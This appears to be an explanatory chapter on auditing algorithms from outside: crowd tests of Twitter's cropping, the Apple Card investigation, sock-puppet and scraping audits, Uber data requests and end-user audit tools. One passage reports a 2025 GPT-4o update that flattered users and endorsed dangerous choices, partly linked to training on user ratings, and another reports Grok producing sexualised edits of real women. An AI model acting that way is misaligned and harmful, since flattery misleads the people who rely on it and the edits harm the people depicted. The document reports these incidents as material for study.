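The company then ran a larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, collected photographs of celebrities along with their recorded gender and ethnicity, and joined random pairs side by side. They tested 10,000 pairs for each comparison between two groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. The table combines their result for white women and Black men with the rounded figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An algorithm with no preference would choose each group 50% of the time.

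| Comparison | Group chosen more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, although it was much smaller than the posts about McConnell and Obama suggested, especially in comparisons between men. They were wrong about gender. People had posted examples of the algorithm choosing men over women, but the measurement found a preference for women twice as large as the overall preference for white people.

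The margin of error reflects only the random selection of photographs from this collection. The collection included just 213 white women, so each appeared about 47 times in every comparison involving that group. The portraits were of celebrities and may not resemble what most people post.

A further experiment suggests the racial result is less stable. Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing the scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the algorithm now favoured Black faces. The scores therefore depended partly on the rest of the picture. The researchers tentatively attribute the racial disparity to contrast, because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain why the user's 92 trials, which used a plain white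 background, gave the opposite result. They add that a technical explanation doesn't excuse the disparity.

Yee and colleagues also explain how a slight preference could look so extreme to users. When two faces have nearly equal scores, the algorithm still shows one and cuts out the other, and everyone who uploads or shares that picture sees the same choice. They call this *argmax bias*, after the mathematical term for picking whichever option scores highest.

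Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped to women's bodies. In January 2019 the technology site VentureBeat posted a picture of two men and two women, all AI researchers, and Twitter's preview kept the men's heads but showed the women's chests. Few people joined in testing this complaint. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that no more than three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt.

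Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, reached a very different result from outside the company. They tested full-length photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops. Computer Vision News (2022) reports that they used 336 such photographs, taken at red-carpet events, and that as many as 79% were cropped to focus on the body. Both results could be correct. If lettering draws the crop, a woman standing in front of logos at waist height is close to the worst case, and a general collection of celebrity photographs would contain few such pictures. Yee and colleagues accept that a crop of this kind can demean a woman whatever caused it, since people who see the picture know nothing about the model.

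They recommended removing the automatic crop, mainly because the meaning of a crop depends on who is in the photograph, which the model can't detect. Cutting out a dark-skinned person means something different if the two people pictured are software engineers than if they are criminals, so choosing every group equally often would not solve the problem. Twitter began showing standard-sized photographs in full to some users in March 2021 and to everyone in May, and it offered prizes for finding other biases in the old code.

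The public tests had weaknesses, but they were enough to start the change at Twitter. On 1 October 2020, less than two weeks after Madland's post, the company promised to rely less on the algorithm, even though its own tests still showed no bias. The larger measurement came afterwards.

### How chance results become public evidence

A collection of posts can mislead because people tend to post striking results and forget dull ones. Suppose the cropping algorithm had no preference, and someone tested it with ten different pairs of faces. The chance of it choosing the white face at least nine times would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%, so someone who got that result could reasonably suspect bias. But if 200 people each tried ten pairs, about two of them would get that result by luck, and there is an 88% chance that at least one would. If those two post their results and the other 198 don't,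 readers see only results that look like strong evidence of bias.

By the same calculation, the posts reveal little about the size of a real bias. If the algorithm chose the white face 54% of the time, as in Twitter's overall comparison, about four of the 200 people would see nine or ten white faces. At 63.5%, the rate for white women against Black men, about 14 would. Nobody has counted how many people tried the test, so a reader who sees four such posts can't tell whether they came from 200 people testing a biased system or 400 testing a fair one.

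This kind of selection could explain why users reported a preference for men that the larger test contradicted. If the algorithm chose the woman in 58% of pairs, it would still choose the man in 42%, so users who expected a preference for men could easily find examples. Users could guard against such selection by agreeing on the pairs beforehand and publishing every result. The user who ran 92 trials did something close to this. At least one other user warned during the discussion that single examples could not establish a systematic bias.

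### What people contributed

Li and colleagues studied what people posted about four cases: Twitter's cropping, ImageNet Roulette, the Apple Card, and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white. They collected 33,597 tweets and kept the 17,984 that were relevant. They sorted 1,800 of these by hand into five roles, then used the sorted tweets to train a classifier, which labelled the full set with about 88% accuracy. The table gives the percentage of tweets in each role.

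| Role | What the tweet does | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising | Suggests why the system behaves this way, or how to test it | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Evidence collection | Shares a result or personal experience | 9.7 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 3.7 |
| Amplification | Passes on news, tags people or directs them to information | 4.7 | 30.6 | 17.6 | 85.1 |
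| Contextualisation | Connects the case to wider social or technical issues | 8.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Escalation | Reacts emotionally, often with jokes or swearing | 69.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

Very little of this activity resembles an experiment. Even in the cropping case, where users tested the most explanations, only about one tweet in 18 proposed a hypothesis or a test. Depending on the case, only 6% to 14% of participants posted more than once. The people whose posts got the most likes and retweets were rarely the ones who posted most, and they usually had far more followers.

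Li and colleagues argue that amplification and escalation were especially important for getting a response. Twitter changed its product after a discussion of mostly emotional reactions. Most tweets about the Apple Card passed on news, and a regulator investigated the card. After ImageNet Roulette, ImageNet's maintainers removed about 600,000 pictures from the collection used to train Roulette's classifier. The discussion of Portrait AI had the highest share of evidence but got the weakest response. The app's developer apologised in its description, blamed training pictures that mostly showed people of European ethnicity, and promised a fix, which had not appeared when Li and colleagues wrote.

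Companies fear bad publicity, so it is plausible that they respond to how many people are angry as well as to the quality of the evidence. But four cases are too few to separate this explanation from others. Portrait AI seems to have had a single developer, no celebrities complained about it, and it attracted 1,226 participants compared with 10,160 for Twitter's cropping. Many of its "evidence" tweets also came from people who were just sharing their portraits rather than testing anything.

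In the Apple Card case, the timing weakens the argument further. New York's financial regulator announced its investigation on 9 November 2019, two days after the first complaint, but tweets about the card peaked on 11 November. Much of the amplification therefore came after the regulator had responded. A complaint from one person with a large following may have mattered more than the thousands of tweets that came later.

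### The Apple Card

That first complaint came from David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer. He wrote that his credit limit on the Apple Card, a credit card issued by the bank Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. When the couple asked why, staff told them it was "just the algorithm". Other customers, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs replied that it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status when it made its decisions.

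A married couple is an imperfect natural experiment because lenders assess individuals, and spouses who share a household and often their money can still have very different credit histories. Users also couldn't repeat the test with only the gender changed, as they could with a photograph, and each application could affect the applicant's credit rating. In one counterexample, a journalist writing in Fortune (2019) had a limit of $20,000, while the journalist's husband, who applied later with almost the same credit score, got $7,500. Couples like this had less reason to join an angry thread about sexism, so selective posting may have affected this case even more than the cropping one.

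The regulator had access to evidence that users couldn't see. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed the bank's data on about 400,000 applicants from New York State (Crowdfund Insider, 2021). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the department found no unlawful "disparate treatment" or "disparate impact". Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their sex, while disparate impact covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage one sex without sufficient justification.

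The technology blog Pixel Envy quotes the department's central finding that women and men "with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes". The department could also explain the decision behind every complaint it received. Some of the confusion came from shared cards. An authorised user of a spouse's card is not the account holder, and a lender doesn't have to treat the two alike.

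The users could still have seen real differences. Suppose a couple has shared a credit card in the husband's name for 20 years. He has a long credit history and she has a short one, so a lender that gives low limits to everyone with a short history will give her a lower limit. Men with short histories get the same low limits, so a comparison of women and men with similar records shows no difference. But if more wives than husbands have short histories, wives will still get lower limits on average. The users complained about the limits, while the regulator mainly compared people with similar records.

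The department acknowledged part of this problem. Warwick, in *Apple Card investigation finds no evidence of gender bias*, quotes its warning that the data lenders use to build models "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes". Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, said that both credit scoring and the laws against discrimination in lending needed strengthening. Li and colleagues quote a journalist who argued that the investigation's methods fell far short of what algorithm auditors would now expect, and that the card did discriminate.

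The complaints led to some changes. Banking Dive reports that the companies took steps to improve transparency, helped rejected applicants build their credit, and changed a rule that had made customers wait six months before appealing their limits. The department had criticised the bank's customer service, so the users seem to have been right that nobody could give them a proper explanation. Li and colleagues count the Apple Card among the successful audits because it led to an investigation. That is a reasonable definition of success for a protest, but it doesn't depend on whether the suspicion was correct.

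### Chatbots and image generators

A change that affects all of a chatbot's users at once can become obvious in public, even though most people see its answers in private. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting dangerous decisions, such as giving up prescribed medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

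A screenshot doesn't show what the user told the chatbot earlier, but many people who had used the older version for months noticed the change in the same week, which helped to rule out one person's unusual conversation as the cause. OpenAI then confirmed the problem. On 2 May, it explained that its automated evaluations and tests on a small group of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

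OpenAI also said it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably contributed to the flattery. If so, users' private ratings had helped cause the fault that users later exposed by complaining in public.

In the scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), one altered picture was enough to show the harm, without any comparison. Around the start of January 2026, users were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and it often posted the altered pictures publicly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and X announced two days later that it had blocked such edits of real people. Anyone who repeated the request to see whether it still worked risked making another sexualised picture of somebody who hadn't agreed to it. Open public testing is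 therefore much harder to defend for a tool like Grok than for the cropping algorithm, which crowds could test thousands of times without hurting anyone.

### The limits of pressure from below

DeVrio and colleagues looked at the wider range of things people do about algorithmic harm when they have no direct power over the system. They collected 96 documented cases containing 169 responses and sorted these by how they use power:

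- *Protecting* responses make the system safer for oneself or others. Food delivery workers in China, for example, ignored the routes their apps suggested and took shortcuts they knew.
- *Pressuring* responses try to force whoever controls the system to change it, through publicity, complaints, boycotts or the law.
- *Strengthening* responses build people's ability to do either of these, for example by forming a group or gathering evidence.

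One response can do more than one of these things. When Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together to fake a shortage and raise fares, they protected their incomes and put pressure on the companies. DeVrio and colleagues class investigating a system only as strengthening. Testing gives people better arguments, but it puts no pressure on a company until someone publicises the results or takes them to an authority. This supports Li and colleagues' point about amplification, although the taxonomy doesn't rate how well the responses worked. The taxonomy also relies on responses that left some public trace, and cases from richer countries were overrepresented from the start.

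Most of the work of responding falls on the people the system has already harmed. In the documented cases these were often people of colour and sexual and gender minorities. They have to notice the problem, prove it, and explain it in terms that a company or a legislator will accept. Some can't use the stronger kinds of pressure. A driver who depends on a ride-hailing app for a living can't easily leave it, and protest is much more dangerous in some countries than in others. People often don't know whom to blame or even contact, and those who assume that a computer must be right may blame themselves.

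Publicity can also spread the harm it is meant to stop. Families sued Amazon because its recommendations had grouped together products that people used for suicide, and a lawyer publicised the cases widely. The publicity put pressure on the company but also made more people aware of the method. Amazon said that customer safety was a priority and kept selling the products.

Companies can also undo a fix, or their products can expand beyond what it covers. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation service from assigning stereotyped genders to professions, but users found the same problem in other languages the next year. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he disbanded its AI ethics team, which had included two of the three researchers behind the cropping study.

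Even a quick and complete reversal may come too late for some people. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped A-level exams, an algorithm calculated students' grades. Students in many countries protested, and the authorities replaced these grades with ones from teachers. DeVrio and colleagues note that the students' results still differed from those they would have had without the algorithm.

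## How outside auditors measure systems they cannot open

The public tests of Twitter's cropping algorithm were hard to interpret because nobody had agreed beforehand on which photographs to use or counted the unremarkable results. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups who audit from outside try to avoid this problem by deciding what to compare before they start and recording every result. They usually can't see the code, so they collect data by creating artificial accounts (sock puppets), running scripts that record a system's output (scraping), asking users to share what they saw (data donation), or using the legal right to demand personal data from the company.

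### Sock puppets and the need for identical twins

In a sock puppet audit, the auditor registers accounts that differ in one trait, such as the age given at sign-up, and has software use them all in the same way. The software saves whatever the platform shows each account, and the auditor compares the records.

One simple measure is the overlap between two accounts, which is the number of items both received divided by the number of distinct items either received. Suppose a 16-year-old's account and a 21-year-old's account each receive 90 videos, 69 of them in common. Together they receive 90 + 90 − 69 = 111 distinct videos, so their overlap is 69/111, or about 0.62. The age difference may not explain all of the remaining 0.38.

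But two accounts with the same details would not see the same videos either. Platforms run A/B tests and add some randomness to their feeds. A feed also reacts to what the account has already watched, so a small difference on the first day can grow. The auditor therefore needs a second pair of accounts with identical details. If those two see 90 videos each and share 80, they have seen 100 different videos between them and their overlap is 0.80. Chance alone lowered the overlap by 0.20, so the auditor can attribute only the remaining 0.18 of the first pair's gap to age. Without the identical pair, the auditor would have reported an effect more than twice as large.

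One pair of each kind is still too few. If a dozen identical pairs had overlaps anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, a result of 0.62 would not be unusual. Someone also has to classify the videos to find out whether the teenager saw worse ones or just different ones, because overlap doesn't measure that.

### Advertising to teenagers on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of their personal data. The ban covers only advertisements that someone pays the platform to promote, so it does not cover a video that a cosmetics brand pays an influencer directly to make.

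Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used sock puppets to check what this means for teenagers on TikTok. Each pair had one account aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender, German location and interest. TikTok learned the age only from the date of birth given at registration. On the first day, each account searched for its topic, watched matching videos to the end, liked them and saved them. For the next ten days in December 2025, both accounts in a pair used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day. A language model classified each video by whether its description matched the account's interest. The account watched and liked matching videos and skipped the rest.

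The accounts received 7,095 videos. A second model used three frames from each to classify it, and labelled 1,346 as advertising of some kind. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand; one agreed with the model's category in 90.3% of cases and the other in 88.5%. The researchers also ran a fourth pair of accounts, assigned an interest in politics, but dropped it because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes that neither they nor the model could classify reliably.

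The study measures profiling by comparing each account with accounts of the same age that had other interests. If 92% of the promotion shown to the teenager interested in beauty is about beauty, compared with 6% for the other teenagers, the profiling effect is 86 percentage points. The table gives the share of advertising that matched the account's interest, with the baseline from the comparison accounts in the last column of each half.

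| Account | Ads bought from TikTok: match | Baseline | Other promotion: match | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 5% (1 of 21) | 29% | 92% (136 of 148) | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 33% (2 of 6) | 17% | 64% (154 of 240) | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 4% | 89% (40 of 45) | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 19% (58 of 301) | 9% | 92% (214 of 233) | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 43% (3 of 7) | 10% | 93% (41 of 44) | 0% |
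| Gaming, 21 | 24% (49 of 208) | 9% | 88% (82 of 93) | 1% |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban and that the ban doesn't cover most of the advertising teenagers see. The second conclusion is much better supported. The three teenage accounts received only 28 bought advertisements, against 515 for the adults, and 28 is far too few to show that TikTok doesn't profile minors. The teenager interested in gaming had a higher match than any adult account, though on just seven advertisements. The low total does suggest that TikTok limits how much of this advertising minors see, although in the beauty pair the teenager received more of it than the adult.

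The study also reports that profiling of teenagers through other promotion was five to eight times stronger than profiling of adults through bought advertisements, but this compares two kinds of advertising as well as two ages. For other promotion alone, the effect was 84 to 93 points for teenagers and 60 to 87 for adults. With three pairs and no identical twins, the audit can't show whether age contributed to even that difference. The effect of interest, however, is too large for chance to explain.

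The meaning of the effect is more debatable. An account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, and most of the promotion hidden among them will be about beauty too. The results don't show that TikTok treats these promotions differently from any other post. Solarova and colleagues would reply that this is the problem, since teenagers get closely matched advertising whether or not anyone aimed it at them. Only 14 of the 237 promotional posts shown to the teenagers carried TikTok's disclosure label. The model classified the rest as promotional based on signs such as discount codes and hashtags, so some creators may have disclosed the advertising without using the label, and others may just have liked a product.

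The study was small, with three usable pairs of accounts on one platform in one country, but it took a lot of work. The team had to make the accounts look human enough that TikTok wouldn't ban them, rent machines powerful enough to process video, and watch the accounts the whole time they ran. The accounts were also new, had one interest each and ran in a desktop browser, so they were probably unlike most teenagers' accounts.

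### Scraping and the chatbot voting test

Scraping is a simpler method, in which a script sends queries to the system and collects the replies. The script can repeat its queries as often as the auditor likes, and the auditor can then compare replies across queries, products or dates. Latanya Sweeney collected advertisements for 2,000 names this way. The auditor writes every query, so they can easily change a single word. But a script that isn't logged in misses whatever the system personalises, and some sites block scripts or serve them different pages.

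Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good applied this method to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the design and the results up to late October. The testers asked about 63 close races, using common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers and about 1.6 million citations.

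In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. According to Gardner, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to about a third of these questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The products refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

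Saving the citations let the auditors trace some errors to their source. In October a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm had appeared in AI answers about 15 races.

The results of such a test also depend on how the testers reach each chatbot. They can use the public app or the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests straight to the model. Gardner doesn't say which one this test used. In the public app, the same model comes with its maker's own instructions and features, which can change what a voter sees. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an account of a similar test in 2024, mentions an Anthropic trial of a pop-up that sent people with election questions to the voting site TurboVote. OpenAI promises in *Election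 information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to display registration and polling details from Democracy Works, the nonprofit that runs TurboVote. A test through the API could easily miss such notices.

An auditor could measure the difference by putting the same questions to the API and the public app on the same day, several times each. Like the identical sock puppets, the repeats would show how much the results vary when nothing else changes, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Errors found through the API still matter, since people use products built on it, but they are not evidence about the public app.

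Questions taken from autocomplete suggestions also may not resemble what people write to a chatbot, since the suggestions reflect what people type into a search box. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, a research agenda for studying chatbots and politics, argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real conversations to be meaningful. The companies hold the best evidence of what those conversations look like. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week and estimates that 0.51% of Claude conversations in the United States were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for. An outside auditor can't check these figures or see how people worded their questions.

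Auditors also have to decide what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), another audit of election answers, points out that voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An audit of many races therefore needs an up-to-date answer key for each place. Tests by the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of queries about races for governor, so an auditor who counted incomplete lists as errors would have judged it far less accurate.

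### Data donation

Auditors need a person's cooperation to find out what that person saw on a given day, because an artificial account or a script cannot show this. In data donation, volunteers install a browser extension that records parts of the pages they visit, or they download their own history from a platform and give it to the auditor. The auditor then compares donors with each other, or the same donors over time.

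Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* why outside measurement is worthwhile. Two people could once assume that they had seen much the same newspaper front page or evening news. With a personalised feed, each person sees something different, usually alone, so neither the user nor society has an overall picture. The researchers built a browser plug-in called Robin to collect what people in the Netherlands encountered in news, politics, health and shopping. Because such a plug-in could also capture bank pages or private messages, the team kept a list of permitted websites and a form for justifying each addition.

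Donated data is realistic, but it makes causes hard to separate. If the women in a group of donors see fewer advertisements for engineering jobs than the men do, an employer may have excluded women, the platform may have learned from earlier clicks, or the women may have searched for such jobs less often. The donated data would look the same in all three cases. An auditor could follow up with sock puppets that differ only in gender, which would at least rule out differences in searching.

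The donors are also volunteers, and people who install research software are probably more interested in technology or more suspicious of platforms than most users. People who browse on their phones may be unable to take part. Some donors may behave differently because they know somebody is recording them.

### Uber drivers and the legal right to data

People in the UK and the European Union can make a data subject access request, which requires an organisation to give them a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Each reply covers one person, but an auditor who combines hundreds of replies can study a company's internal records, including information that users never see on screen.

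*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering over 1.5 million trips, mostly between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to keep a fixed share of every fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid. Some asked their passengers, a practice Uber then banned. One driver found that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

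Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that supports gig workers, made the requests with the drivers' written permission. A reply usually contained 40 to 45 files. No trip number connected the fares to the payments, so the researchers matched them by time. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure. The drivers were particularly interested in trends in their monthly net pay. Most also valued a graph that showed hourly pay with and without the time spent waiting for a job. In the session, the line that counted waiting became known as "the real line". An employment tribunal had ruled that waiting was working time, but Uber didn't pay for it.

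When waiting time is counted, Uber drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. By Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting time, it fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Much of the loss therefore came from longer waits.

The records also showed that Uber and its drivers were both right about its share of fares. Uber maintained that its average cut had stayed at 25%, while many drivers were sure it was taking more. The mean was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. If Uber keeps 29% of the fare on nine equal trips and loses 11% on a tenth, its mean cut is 25%, even though it took more than that on nine of the ten trips. Uber's share also tended to be largest on the most expensive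 trips. After paying the driver, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour on a trip, up 38% from £8.47.

That last comparison lacks fare data from the most useful year, because the field that had held the passenger's fare contained something else from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic.

The 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000 in the UK, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing hourly pay before and after the change for the 114 drivers who had records from both periods. Of these, 93 earned less afterwards and 21 earned more. Comparing drivers with themselves removes the effect of differences in their starting pay, but the result could still be biased if drivers volunteered because their pay had just fallen.

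Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers said many newcomers had joined around the same time, which would lengthen every driver's wait under any pricing system. The study's claim that pay became unpredictable also seems weak. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay very poorly, but one trained on trips from 2017 did fairly well, with an R² of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect prediction. If dynamic pricing had made old experience useless, the 2017 model should have failed too. Some of the models may simply have been unstable.

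### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Realism | Control | Coverage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Limited, because accounts are new and simplified | High, if the audit includes identical accounts | A few accounts, but everything shown to them | Keeping accounts running and classifying what they see |
| Scraping | Depends on whether the script uses the public product | High over the wording, low over personalisation | Very large numbers of public replies or pages | Checking the answers, since collecting them is cheap |
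| Data donation | High | Low | Whatever volunteers see on the devices recorded | Recruiting people, maintaining software and protecting privacy |
| Data requests | High, because the records come from the company | Low | Years of history, limited to what the company keeps and releases | Lawyers, organisers and months of cleaning data |

The methods that give the auditor the most control tend to be the least realistic, so a convincing audit may need to combine two methods. Data donated by real teenagers could show whether the TikTok results hold outside a simulated account. A sock puppet would be of little use for auditing Uber, because a simulated driver can't complete real trips.

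### Terms of service and the law

Many platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated collection, which rules out most sock puppet and scraping audits. The quickest penalty is a ban, which ends the research. The company may also sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers also feared criminal charges, because prosecutors had sometimes treated breaking a website's terms as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking.

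Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers who described the five audit designs, wanted to test websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles, as did other academics and journalists. In 2016 they went to court to challenge the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which could make it a crime to break a website's terms. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

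Neither ruling prevents a company from suing. The data company hiQ Labs, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that this probably wasn't hacking, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2023 X sued a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about the platform, and accused it of scraping posts. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A small organisation that can't afford to defend itself may avoid such research even if it would have a good chance of winning. European researchers may have more protection. Solarova and colleagues accept that their bots may have broken TikTok's terms, but argue that the Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' data access permit it.

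Data donation can get researchers banned too. New York University's Ad Observer, a browser extension, collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts. It said the extension gathered information about people who hadn't consented, and cited its obligations under a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

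Data requests don't need the company's permission, but the company can delay or dispute them. Binns and colleagues report that getting replies from platforms often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

The companies' privacy objections have some basis. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz on Facebook collected data about tens of millions of people, most of whom had never taken it, and the data went to a political consultancy. Security is also a real concern, because a platform can't easily distinguish an auditor's fake accounts from a spammer's, and somebody testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same requests as somebody who wants to make one. But a company can use either argument to block an embarrassing audit, and outsiders would have trouble proving that motive.

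A legal safe harbour would protect auditors who follow agreed rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to write one into its terms for journalists and researchers working in the public interest, on condition that they protected users' data. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to AI companies. It proposes that companies commit to not taking legal action against good-faith research and to not suspending the accounts of people who do it. The second commitment is necessary because a company could keep the first and still stop an audit by closing the auditor's account.

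Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers instead, with a fair way to appeal against suspensions. That would work less well for a journalist keeping an investigation secret from the company, or for an ordinary user with no institution to vouch for them. The US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover an audit for racial bias, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

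## Tools that help users gather and report evidence

Most methods that outside auditors use require programming skill, money or legal help, which few ordinary users have. A user who suspects a problem may not know what to test next, rarely has enough results for a meaningful count, and often leaves out details that others need to check the claim. Researchers have built tools to help with each of these problems. They call this help *scaffolding*, meaning examples, prompts and interface features that guide users through an audit. Scaffolding also affects what people find, and sometimes how much they think about it.

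### Auditing a comment filter with 20 labels

Perspective is a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País use it to send comments to a human reviewer, label them or reject them automatically. A user who disagrees with one score has only anecdotal evidence of a problem. To show that Perspective's scores are wrong across a whole subject, the user would normally have to rate thousands of comments by hand.

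IndieLabel, the tool that Lam and colleagues built for *End-User Audits*, predicts most of those ratings instead. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes how an audit works:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the line between toxic and non-toxic.
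2. A model spends about 30 seconds learning from these ratings and predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The user picks a topic, which is a group of comments that share certain words, or creates a new one. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree with the predicted ratings and where they differ.
4. The user reads individual comments, selects some as evidence, and writes a report explaining what Perspective gets wrong.

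An audit of several topics in IndieLabel takes about half an hour. The tool treats the user's opinion as the standard, and its chart shows how far Perspective departs from it. Testers usually treat a model's output as the standard and ask users what they think of it.

### How the tool predicts a user's ratings

The predictions come from *collaborative filtering*, a technique that video and shopping sites use for recommendations. It starts with a grid that has a row for each person, a column for each item, and ratings in the few cells where a person has rated an item. YouTube's grid would have 2.6 billion rows and 800 million columns, based on figures in Nanavati's lecture *Recommender Systems* (2022). In IndieLabel, the rows represent the annotators whose ratings make up the toxicity system's training data, and the user is added as another row. This works only if the dataset keeps each annotator's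 ratings, and many datasets keep only the average.

The version of the tool that Lam released as *indie-label* fills the empty cells by *matrix factorisation*. In its standard form, the predicted rating of comment i by user u is

r̂(u, i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + p(u) · q(i)

Here μ is the average of all known ratings, b(u) is how much stricter or more lenient than average the user is, and b(i) is how much more or less toxic than average people find the comment. The last term represents taste. In it, p(u) and q(i) are short lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The term is positive when a comment has qualities that this user objects to more than most people do.

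The computer chooses all these numbers together to make the squared differences between known and predicted ratings as small as possible. It also penalizes large numbers, which stops the model from fitting every quirk in the data.

In the invented example below, Ana, Ben and Cal are annotators, and Dee is using IndieLabel. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

| | Open insult | Mild complaint | Reclaimed slur | Veiled stereotype |
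|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cal | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dee | 2 | 0 | 0 | ? |

The 15 known ratings average 2. Dee is one point more lenient than average, so b(Dee) = −1. The veiled stereotype is about as toxic as the average comment, so its b is 0. These three terms alone would give Dee a predicted rating of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

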